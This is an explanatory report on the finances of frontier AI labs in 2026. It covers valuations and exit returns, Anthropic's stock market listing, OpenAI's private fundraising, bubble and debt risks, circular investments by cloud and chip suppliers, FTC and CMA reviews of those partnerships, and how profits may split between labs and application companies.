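| 3.5 times | 3.67 | 4.22 |
| 20 times | 20.98 | 24.13 |

The 8% column is close to the dilution from Anthropic's stock market listing alone. The row for 3.5 times, Levine's rule of thumb for what a fund has to earn before fees, requires an exit of around $4 trillion. 鲍 cites figures from Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida, showing that the 3,365 technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2025 were worth $4.1 trillion in total at the end of their first trading days. Some of them, such as Amazon, later became far more valuable, so a $4 trillion company is less unusual than the comparison suggests. But few investors at this stage can be counting on 3.5 times their money,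 and many would probably be happy with two.

If the lab is sold privately, even a price well under $965 billion could repay holders of preferred shares in full. In a listing, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and lose that protection.

### One winner, or an automated economy

Some investors expect the most capable model to take most of the market. Customers can often switch models with little effort, so they will probably choose the best one. Its developer can then spend the revenue on training an even better one.

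Easy switching also makes a lead easy to lose. OpenAI was well ahead on revenue until Anthropic overtook it in 2026, and OpenAI's sales then stalled after a muted response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, thinks demand has probably shifted between labs, since Anthropic's revenue is still growing healthily. At the latest run rates, Anthropic has about 62% of the two companies' combined sales, a strong lead but far from the whole market.

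Investors also value both companies at more than $1 trillion each. If one lab is going to take nearly everything, at least one of these prices will turn out to be far too high. The two prices can still be consistent if each is an average over possible outcomes, such as an even chance of being worth $2.5 trillion or nothing, in which case buyers have a 50% chance of losing their investment.

The chance that AI will automate much of the economy can justify almost any price. A lab with a 5% chance of being worth $30 trillion, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of $1.5 trillion, well above the May price. But nobody can check the 5%, and at 2% the expected value is $600 billion, which makes the May price look too high.

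An investor who wants 12% a year and has to wait 15 years should value $30 trillion at about $5.5 trillion today, and a 5% chance of that is worth only $274 billion. The lab also has to keep the gains. Several labs with similar systems could compete the price of automated work down towards the cost of the computing, leaving most of the benefit with customers, and a government might tax or take control of any company that did much of its country's work. This argument probably explains why an investor holds some lab shares better than it explains any particular price.

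### Fear of being left out

A fund manager who wrongly avoids the labs looks much worse than one who loses money alongside everyone else. Buying therefore makes sense for the manager, even when it doesn't for the pension funds whose money the manager invests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, according to Stan.

Fear of missing out can explain a high price but not justify it, because it is not evidence of what a company will earn. The fear can also fade quickly. When OpenAI set a deadline in late October for commitments to its new round, some investors reduced the amounts they had planned to put in, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

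### SpaceX and Anthropic on the stock market

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $161.11, up 19%, which valued the company at about $2.1 trillion (HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026)). In July they fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies. SpaceX's share price is a poor measure of what a frontier lab is worth, because buyers were also paying for rockets and a satellite internet business.

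Anthropic's listing is a much cleaner test. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the largest stock market listing on record. The banks then used their option to sell 147 million more, which took the total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that. Seven technology companies, several of them suppliers to Anthropic, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement. Anthropic therefore took in about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly as much as OpenAI raised in its record private round in March.

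The $83 price was above the $70 to $78 range that Anthropic had set a week earlier, but it still valued the company below the guidance of close to $2 trillion given to investors six weeks before that. Jeff Zell of IPO Boutique, a research firm, told Reuters that asking for less than people expect lets investors bid the price up. Varun Datta, founder of the investment firm Truth Ventures, thought that even at the lower price "much of that success is already reflected".

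Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, fell to close to $97 within about half an hour and ended the day at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price but 13% below the opening price (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)). On November 25 they closed below $83. By December 3 they had risen for six sessions in a row and reached $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). On December 4 they gained another 4.1%, to about $126, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4%.

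A share price that moves by half in six trading sessions is weak evidence of a company's value. The public offering covered only about 1.13 billion of the roughly 13 billion shares, or less than 9%, and most other holders can't sell yet, so a modest change in demand can move the price a lot.

Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of price. Newly listed companies used to wait months to enter such indexes, but some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's listing, and the Nasdaq-100 can now admit a company after 15 trading days. AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) points out that index buying doesn't always lift a share price, as SpaceX's shares fell on the day it joined.

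### Why Anthropic has two valuations

Dina reported that at $78 a share, Anthropic had a basic value of about $1 trillion, which counts only existing shares. Its "fully diluted" value was about $1.4 trillion, which also counts shares that staff and others could receive later through stock options and restricted shares. Options let their holders buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted shares pass to staff once they have worked for long enough.

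Dina's $1.4 trillion implies about 17.9 billion fully diluted shares, and MarketWatch's market value for December 3 implies about 13.1 billion basic shares. The values below use those two counts.

| | Share price | Basic value ($ trillion) | Fully diluted value ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing price | $83.00 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | 1.27 | 1.74 |
| December 3 close | $121.04 | 1.58 | 2.17 |
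| December 4 close | about $126 | 1.64 | 2.26 |

Most headlines use the basic figure. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) rounds the $1.27 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The fully diluted count slightly overstates the company's value, because people who exercise their options pay the company for the shares.

The company's value rose about 42% in the six months between its $965 billion valuation in May and its listing. Private valuations normally use the fully diluted share count, so the better comparison is with the fully diluted value at listing, $1.49 trillion. Subtracting the $118 billion of new money included in that figure leaves about $1.37 trillion. Using the basic value of $1.08 trillion instead would put the gain at only 12%.

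By December 4, the May investors' shares were worth about 2.2 times what they had paid, which is above the "2 times" return in the exit table. Shares bought in the February round, at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, were worth about five times their purchase price. New share awards to staff since those rounds would make both gains somewhat smaller. The gains are on paper until these investors can sell, and on November 25 the May investors would have been up only about 40%.

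The stock market has so far supported Anthropic's private prices, including the highest. But that is based on only 11 trading days, and investors have a short financial record by which to judge the company.

### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI has put off testing its valuation on the stock market. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September it sought private money instead. OpenAI wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but investors offered $1.2 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

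OpenAI then set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investor interest fell short, and it lowered the targets to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By the start of November it had reportedly secured about $11 billion in a round led by Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates. It also planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals. The round was still open on December 1, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported the new listing date. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

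Even the lower target is 47% above OpenAI's post-money valuation in March. But OpenAI is meeting some resistance, since it had to cut both the size and the price of its round, and that does not fit well with Altman's remark about supply and demand. The report of flat sales came out after the cut, so the final terms could be worse.

### The case that this is a bubble

In a bubble, buyers pay more than a company's future profits could justify because they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. PitchBook, whose customers include venture firms, considers an AI bubble likely. According to Ritter, private valuations in general are hard to trust because venture funds have a lot of freedom in valuing what they own. They tend to leave weak companies at old prices while marking up strong ones, which inflates their overall returns.

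*AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, is the best-known estimate of the gap between AI spending and revenue. Cahn started with Nvidia's expected sales of data centre chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled this because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again so that whoever rents out the chips can earn a gross margin of 50%. Customers would therefore have to spend $600 billion on AI to pay for a year's chips. Cahn assumed the industry might actually earn about $100 billion, which he thought generous, leaving a gap of $500 billion.

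Most of the chips in use in late 2026 are ones that Nvidia had delivered by late 2025. Nvidia reported data centre sales of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, or about $205 billion a year. Doubling that twice, as Cahn did, gives a revenue requirement of $819 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate is about $131 billion, or 16% of that requirement. In 2024, the revenue Cahn allowed for the whole industry was 17% of his requirement. Revenue has grown enormously since then, but the requirement has grown too.

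The $131 billion, however, leaves out what Google, Microsoft and Meta earn from AI in their own products, and whatever application companies charge on top of what they pay the labs. It is also actual revenue from two companies, whereas Cahn's $100 billion was a guess that covered most of the industry.

His method also compares the cost of a year's chips with a single year of sales, although chips last for several years. If they last for five, the chips in this example need to bring in about $164 billion a year, which is not far above what the two labs already sell. This objection weakens over time, because each year's purchases add another $164 billion. After five years of buying at the same rate, the chips again need to bring in $819 billion a year, so the outcome depends on whether sales keep growing while chip spending levels off.

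Another reply is that computing is still scarce. Anthropic probably would not have paid short-term prices for half of its computing in the third quarter if data centres had stood empty. Lango's view that customers are moving between labs is also consistent with scarcity. But he calls the OpenAI news arguably the worst since the sell-off in AI shares began, because the optimistic case depends on demand growing exponentially.

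### Borrowing to buy chips

The neoclouds are more exposed than the labs because they buy their chips largely with borrowed money. In May 2025, CoreWeave sold $2 billion of five-year bonds paying 9.25% a year, about twice what the US government was paying to borrow for ten years. Lenders demand such high rates because chips lose value quickly and a neocloud may depend on a few customers. New borrowing has probably not become cheaper since. The government's ten-year rate was 5.02% on December 4, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

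Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. It would pay $259 million a year at 9.25% interest, or $231 million at 5%. If the chips bring in $350 million a year after power and staff, it can afford either. If falling rental prices cut this income by 30%, to $245 million, the company could still make the payments at 5% but would default at 9.25%. A high interest rate therefore leaves a neocloud with less protection in a downturn.

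The industry relies on long contracts with labs, which have to pay even when prices fall. But these contracts protect it only if the labs can pay. On December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales were flat, shares in CoreWeave fell by 12.2% and shares in Nebius, another neocloud, by 11.5%. Shares in Oracle, which signed a $300 billion data centre deal with OpenAI in 2025, fell by 9.5% and reached their lowest price in more than three years.

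### Who would bear the losses

If lab valuations collapsed, the latest buyers would lose the most. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at about $126 would lose a third of their investment if the price fell back to $83, while an investor from the February round would still have more than three times what they put in. The latest buyers increasingly include the general public. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its listing for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), and anyone with a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 will soon own some too. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

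Losses at OpenAI would still fall mainly on private investors, including venture funds' limited partners. Some of that risk has already reached the stock market through SoftBank, a Japanese company that backed OpenAI early. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that SoftBank's shares went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day in Tokyo after the news about OpenAI's sales.

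At infrastructure companies, shareholders would lose money first, then lenders. Lenders could seize the chips, but would be selling them when others were selling too. The large cloud companies could cover a bad year with their other profits, at their shareholders' expense.

Investors in application companies would lose smaller amounts across many more companies, and startups that needed to raise another round soon would be in the most danger. The survivors might benefit, because a glut of chips would make computing cheaper, and the cost of models can determine whether a company like Harvey makes a profit.

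## What does it mean that the labs' suppliers are also their investors?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia provide much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and each has invested in at least one of the two labs. A lab can therefore pay a supplier with money that the supplier invested in it, an arrangement known as a circular deal. This makes it harder to tell how much of the demand for AI computing would exist without the suppliers' investments. The investments have also led competition authorities to ask whether the suppliers have gained control of the labs.

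### Who supplied the largest rounds

| Deal (total in $ billion) | Suppliers' money | Other investors' money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2023 (10) | Microsoft 10 | – |
| Anthropic, several deals in 2023 and 2024 (10.55) | Amazon 8, Google 2.55 | – |
| OpenAI, October 2024 (6.6) | Microsoft about 0.75, Nvidia | Thrive Capital over 1, SoftBank and others |
| OpenAI, March 2025 (40) | – | SoftBank about 30, others about 10 |
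| Anthropic, November 2025 (up to 15) | Nvidia up to 10, Microsoft up to 5 | – |
| OpenAI, March 2026 (122) | Amazon 50, Nvidia 30 | SoftBank 30, others 12 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 (65) | Amazon 5, other large cloud companies 10 | 50 |
| Anthropic's listing, November 2026 (117.6) | Seven technology companies 26 | Buyers in the public offering 91.6 |

Most of the amounts for 2023 and 2024 come from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. The later amounts come mainly from the companies' announcements.

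Suppliers have recently accounted for a larger share of OpenAI's funding than of Anthropic's. Amazon and Nvidia promised 66% of OpenAI's $122 billion round, or 52% excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Suppliers provided 22% of the new money in Anthropic's listing and at least 23% of its May round, a figure that counts only the cloud companies' earlier commitments.

Venture firms and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, supplied much of the rest. Coatue and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's February 2026 round. Some financial investors also help build the labs' data centres. SoftBank and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, are partners in Stargate, a venture that planned to start by investing $100 billion in computing infrastructure for OpenAI. SoftBank counts as a financial investor in the table, but through Stargate it also has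 an interest in how much computing OpenAI buys.

Google, Nvidia and AMD led the group that bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's listing, according to Dina. The others were Microsoft, TSMC and the chip companies Broadcom and Micron. In September, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion. Reuters reported that TSMC would invest up to $1 billion across Anthropic and OpenAI. If Nvidia invested the full $10 billion and TSMC put its full $1 billion into Anthropic, the other five bought a combined $15 billion or so.

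Not all of the $26 billion was a new commitment, because Google's purchase partly met existing obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

Suppliers have reasons to invest beyond selling more computing. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes the stakes as hedges on the technology companies' own AI work. Google, for example, would lose business if Anthropic's Claude beat its Gemini models, but its shares in Anthropic would gain value.

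### A circular deal, step by step

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab at a post-money valuation of $100 billion.

1. The cloud company pays $10 billion and receives 10% of the lab's shares. It has exchanged cash for shares of the same stated value, so it records no expense.
2. Over the next year, the lab spends $8 billion of the money on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company records $8 billion of revenue. Chips, power and staff cost it $5 billion, so it also records an operating profit of $3 billion.
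3. The lab then raises money from a new investor at a pre-money valuation of $200 billion. The cloud company's shares are now worth $20 billion on paper, and it can report a gain of $10 billion.

The cloud company has received $8 billion of its $10 billion investment back as sales and still holds all its shares. If its other sales stayed at $100 billion, its total sales grew by 8%, all of it funded by its own investment. No outside money entered the deal until the third step.

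The deal still costs the cloud company something. If the lab fails before the third step and the shares become worthless, the company has paid out $10 billion and made a $3 billion profit on the servers, so it has lost $7 billion. The real cost depends on what else it could have done with the servers. If other customers would have paid $8 billion for them, it has lost the full $10 billion. If the servers would otherwise have stood idle, and running them added only $1 billion to costs it had already paid, it has lost only $3 billion.

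A cloud company can therefore fund its own sales cheaply only when it has spare data centre capacity. The short-term prices that Anthropic paid in 2026 suggest that customers were waiting for capacity, but some of those customers were probably other labs spending investors' money, so the scarcity is not fully independent evidence of demand.

A circular deal can also raise a lab's valuation. If the deal brings the cloud company $3 billion of extra profit, the company can pay $10 billion for a 10% stake that it thinks is worth $7 billion and still break even. The announced valuation would be $100 billion, although the buyer thinks the lab is worth $70 billion. Later investors who use the announced figure as a guide may not know how much of it reflects the computing contract.

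### Ordinary supplier finance or inflated demand?

Suppliers in many industries help customers pay. Carmakers, for example, lend to car buyers, who repay the loans from their wages. Such a sale is as real as any other if the customer can eventually pay with money that doesn't come from the supplier. In the late 1990s, makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to new phone companies, which used the loans to buy the makers' equipment. Many of those phone companies went bankrupt when they failed to attract enough subscribers, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and the future sales.

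A supplier's investment inflates demand only by the amount the lab would not have bought without it. If the lab in the example would have spent $5 billion on the same servers anyway, using money from customers or other investors, the deal added only $3 billion of sales. Outsiders can't observe what the lab would have bought, but they can get some idea from its accounts of whether it needed the money.

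Anthropic's accounts suggest that its customers have paid for most of its computing. By October 2026, it had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In the first nine months of 2026 alone, its computing cost about $19 billion and its revenue was $33.2 billion. Suppliers' investments therefore can't explain much of what Anthropic has bought so far, although a large cash reserve probably makes it more willing to sign long contracts.

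OpenAI depended much more on investors in 2025, when its payments to Microsoft alone exceeded its revenue. Most of the money it raised that year came from SoftBank, so Microsoft's sales to OpenAI depended on investors, but not necessarily on Microsoft's own investment. Suppliers' sales to OpenAI could depend more on their own investments now that Amazon and Nvidia have promised most of its 2026 round.

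The early deals were closer to circular than the recent ones. Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips, while Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Even the full $15 billion would pay for only half of the contract.

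Even if Google had bought the entire $26 billion placement, its investment would have covered only 21% of Anthropic's $121.3 billion of contracts with Google's cloud business. The suppliers' investments can therefore pay for only a small part of the largest contracts. Most of the money has yet to arrive, and the suppliers are building data centres on the assumption that the labs' customers or new investors will provide it.

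Defenders of these deals argue that a supplier gives a young company something it needs and shares the risk. When the UK regulator closed its review of Amazon's deal with Anthropic, Amazon said its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. Anthropic's models have become strong competitors to Amazon's own.

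The main objection is that a supplier's losses would all come at once. If the lab in the example stopped growing, the cloud company would lose a customer that brings in $3 billion a year in profit just as its $10 billion of shares in the lab fell in value. It might also struggle to fill its data centres, because the lab's troubles could be a sign of weak demand everywhere.

A supplier's financial trouble can also affect the lab. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing providers depend on outside finance. If they lost it, the capacity Anthropic has contracted for "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) reports.

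The evidence up to late 2026 fits supplier finance better than invented demand, at least for Anthropic. It is weaker for OpenAI, because OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn and it still needs outside money. Whether a lab's revenue grows fast enough to meet its contracts matters more than the size of the investment.

### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships for a study, which it can do without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff had access to internal documents up to September 2024 and published their findings in January 2025, with many details blacked out. The findings cover Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, and not every term they describe applies to all three.

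The cloud companies had rights to a share of the labs' revenue as well as their stakes. According to press reports, this included revenue from the labs' direct sales of access to their models, so a cloud company could earn money even when a customer bought from the lab. Microsoft's stake was a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, rather than ordinary shares.

The labs had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Internal documents suggest that more than one cloud company saw its investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, the risk seemed small because the cloud company could sell the computing to someone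 else or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. One lab also couldn't release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service with a much better model.

The exchange of technical information may have been worth as much to the cloud companies as their shares in the labs. Some had access to model specifications and development methods. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what AI infrastructure would need in future years, which would help it decide where to build data centres and what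 chips to design.

The labs benefited too. Some of their discounts on computing were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, though FTC staff didn't compare them with discounts that other large customers had negotiated privately. The labs also received technical support and helped shape the cloud companies' chips.

FTC staff identified three risks to competition. A cloud company might limit the computing available to its partner's rivals, a lab might find it costly to change suppliers, and a cloud company could use what it learned from a lab to compete against that lab. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive startups of key inputs, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*.

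Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study's findings about the contracts but rejected its discussion of risks as speculation. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He still wrote that the FTC must stop large technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers. Ferguson was chairing the FTC by September 2026, so his view of the evidence matters more than Khan's for any future case.

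These relationships have also changed since the study. In 2024 each cloud company had one main lab partner, but by late 2026 Amazon and Microsoft had both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic can move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips according to price and performance. These arrangements make Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

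Anthropic still relies on the cloud companies as a group. EconoTimes reports that sales through their marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% a year earlier. Those sales came to roughly $14.6 billion, and Anthropic pays fees on them to companies that also supply its computing and own its shares.

### Did the investors gain control?

Merger law applies to these partnerships only if an investor has gained enough control over a lab, and authorities differ on how much is enough. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal if it passes two main tests.

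The control test has three levels. Material influence means the investor can affect the other company's policy, such as its commercial strategy. De facto control means the investor can decide that policy, and legal control means it owns a controlling interest. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

A deal meets the size test if the target has enough UK turnover (more than £70 million when the CMA reviewed Anthropic's partnerships) or if the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA also has only four months to act after a completed deal takes place or becomes known, whichever is later.

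| Partnership | Decision | Control | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | Too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover too small, share of supply left undecided |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Left undecided |

The CMA concluded in all three cases that it had no power to go further, so it never decided whether any of the partnerships harmed competition.

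The CMA ended its review of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic only because Anthropic's UK sales were too low and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* lists several rights that could have given Amazon influence. Amazon could advise Anthropic on significant business issues, and Anthropic had to tell Amazon about any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

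The CMA looked harder at Google's influence, examining its non-voting shares and loans, its consultation rights, its supply of computing and its role in selling Claude, as well as many internal documents. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* concludes that none of these ties gave Google material influence over Anthropic's policy. Google and Anthropic first set out some of Google's rights in an October 2022 letter, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

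Microsoft came closest to being found to control a lab. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft helped bring him back. Microsoft had hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) says Microsoft was influential in these events but did not drive them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition to reinstate Altman.

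Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing limited OpenAI's ability to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the plan didn't go ahead. OpenAI at first told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in a later submission it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs.

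But OpenAI had raised money from new investors, agreed a deal with Apple and developed its models independently. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft also gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which allowed Stargate to go ahead. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but couldn't decide its policy.

Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI would have been enough for a review if it had been newly acquired, but Microsoft had held it since 2019 and the CMA's deadline had long passed. In 2019, the CMA hadn't thought the investment worth investigating because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 didn't count as a new merger either, because the CMA judged that Microsoft's level of influence had stayed the same. An investor could therefore gain influence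 while a lab was too small to attract attention, then invest far more once the lab was important, without either step triggering a full review.

Under EU merger rules, the European Commission could review Microsoft's partnership only if there had been "a change of control on a lasting basis", a spokesperson told Fortune (2024). Influence short of control isn't enough. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said a thorough review had found no lasting control and that the Commission was closing that part of its work. She said it would look instead at whether "certain exclusivity clauses" in the contract could harm competitors, according to The Decoder.

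Germany's competition authority had also decided in November 2023 that it couldn't review the partnership. It found that OpenAI had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained influence over it. The UK regulator missed its chance to review the partnership in 2019 for a similar reason.

Authorities can use rules against anticompetitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position to challenge a contract that harms rivals, even if it involves no change of control. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reported on December 1, 2026, that regulators in the EU and the United States were investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry.

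Anthropic has also outgrown the size test that ended Amazon's case. If only 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from the UK, that would be about $330 million, several times the £70 million threshold. But a new review would require a new deal that gave an investor more influence. Siegler thinks the technology companies keep their stakes below controlling levels because control would concern regulators. The non-voting shares that the seven companies bought in November are consistent with that, although Anthropic also has its own reasons for not giving its suppliers votes.

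## Will the labs or the companies built on them earn the profits?

A law firm pays Harvey and Harvey pays a lab, so Harvey and the lab divide what the law firm is willing to spend. Some investors and economists expect the labs to keep most of it, because an application company rents its core technology from a supplier that can raise its prices, cut off access or launch a similar product. Others expect several labs to offer models of similar quality at falling prices. Application companies would then buy models as factories buy electricity, and the profits would go to whoever had the customers, their data and a place in their daily work.

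Neither the labs nor the companies built on them have made much profit yet. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI lost far more in 2025. The largest profits have gone to the chip maker Nvidia, which had net income of $31.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### Why inventors often don't profit

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist Teece's revision of his 1986 paper, explains why companies that invent something often earn little from it. Much depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, sales staff and repair services.

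His main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use it, and EMI couldn't provide enough. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment to hospitals and could copy the scanner's essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, and General Electric soon overtook both. In 1979 the EMI engineer who invented the scanner shared a Nobel Prize, and the failing scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover.

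A complementary asset gives its owner power only if others can't easily get one. Teece calls an asset generic if it is general-purpose equipment that anyone can buy, and specialised if it has to fit the invention. When an invention is easy to copy and one company controls a specialised asset, that company could in theory take all the profit.

Inventors do better when they can withhold part of an invention. Petrochemical companies license their processes but often keep secret the recipe for the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction. A licensee that breaks the contract can lose its supply of catalyst and may have to close the plant. An application company that rents a model is in a similar position, because it buys ongoing access without ever receiving the model itself.

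Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's theory to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* and argue that labs can't keep their technical knowledge secret for long. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked online in March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30% of the new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

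They still expect a few companies to dominate foundation models, because six complementary assets are much harder to copy than the knowledge:

- computing power for training
- the capacity to run models for many users
- safety procedures
- performance tests
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users, which improves the model and so attracts more users

Newcomers would mostly be limited to building applications, as they are on smartphones, where Apple and Google control the operating systems. The three economists thought the best hope of avoiding this was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its competitors. They had Meta in mind, but Harvey built its model on one from Moonshot, a Chinese startup.

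The same theory can also support the case for the application companies. If the lab's model is the invention, a hospital's trust in Abridge and a law firm's years of documents stored in Harvey are complementary assets that the lab lacks. User feedback is also on the economists' list, and application companies collect a lot of it. The theory predicts that profits go to whichever side is harder to replace, but it doesn't predict which side that will be.

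### Dividing $65

Suppose a law firm would pay up to $100 for a piece of work done with the best model. The application company spends $20 on its own staff and software, and the lab spends $15 running the model, which leaves $65 to divide.

| Can customers find a similar application? | Can the application company find another model? | Lab keeps | Application company keeps | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
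| No | Yes, equally good | $0 | $65 | $0 |
| No | Yes, but the work would be worth only $80 | $20 | $45 | $0 |
| Yes | No | $65 | $0 | $0 |
| Yes | Yes, equally good | $0 | $0 | $65 |

In the second row, the application company could switch to the weaker model and still make $45, so the lab can charge only $20 more than its running cost. If neither side can be replaced, the split depends on bargaining.

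The lab's $15 doesn't include the cost of developing the model. If equally good models were always available at running cost, no lab could recover its fixed costs, and labs would have to spend less or find another way to pay for research. The situations in the first and last rows are therefore unlikely to continue unless someone keeps paying for models without expecting to profit from selling them, as Meta can.

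### A forecast from January 2023

Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023) wrote an early and influential account of this question, *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in all three layers. They estimated that application companies spent 20% to 40% of their revenue on running and adapting models, and that model companies spent about half of theirs on cloud computing. By these estimates, cloud companies received $10 to $20 of every $100 that customers paid for applications. They thought infrastructure companies had gained the most by then, but found no lasting advantage in any layer.

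The prediction about infrastructure was right. Nvidia's quarterly data centre sales were $3.8 billion when it was made, and more than 13 times that three years later. The estimate for the labs has also held up well, since Anthropic's compute bill was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

The essay said that most model companies hadn't reached a large commercial scale, but that OpenAI could become a massive business. OpenAI did, and so did Anthropic, which the essay mentioned only as one of several labs catching up. The essay also expected "many, many players" at every level. That prediction has fared worse among the labs, where two companies have most of the revenue from selling models.

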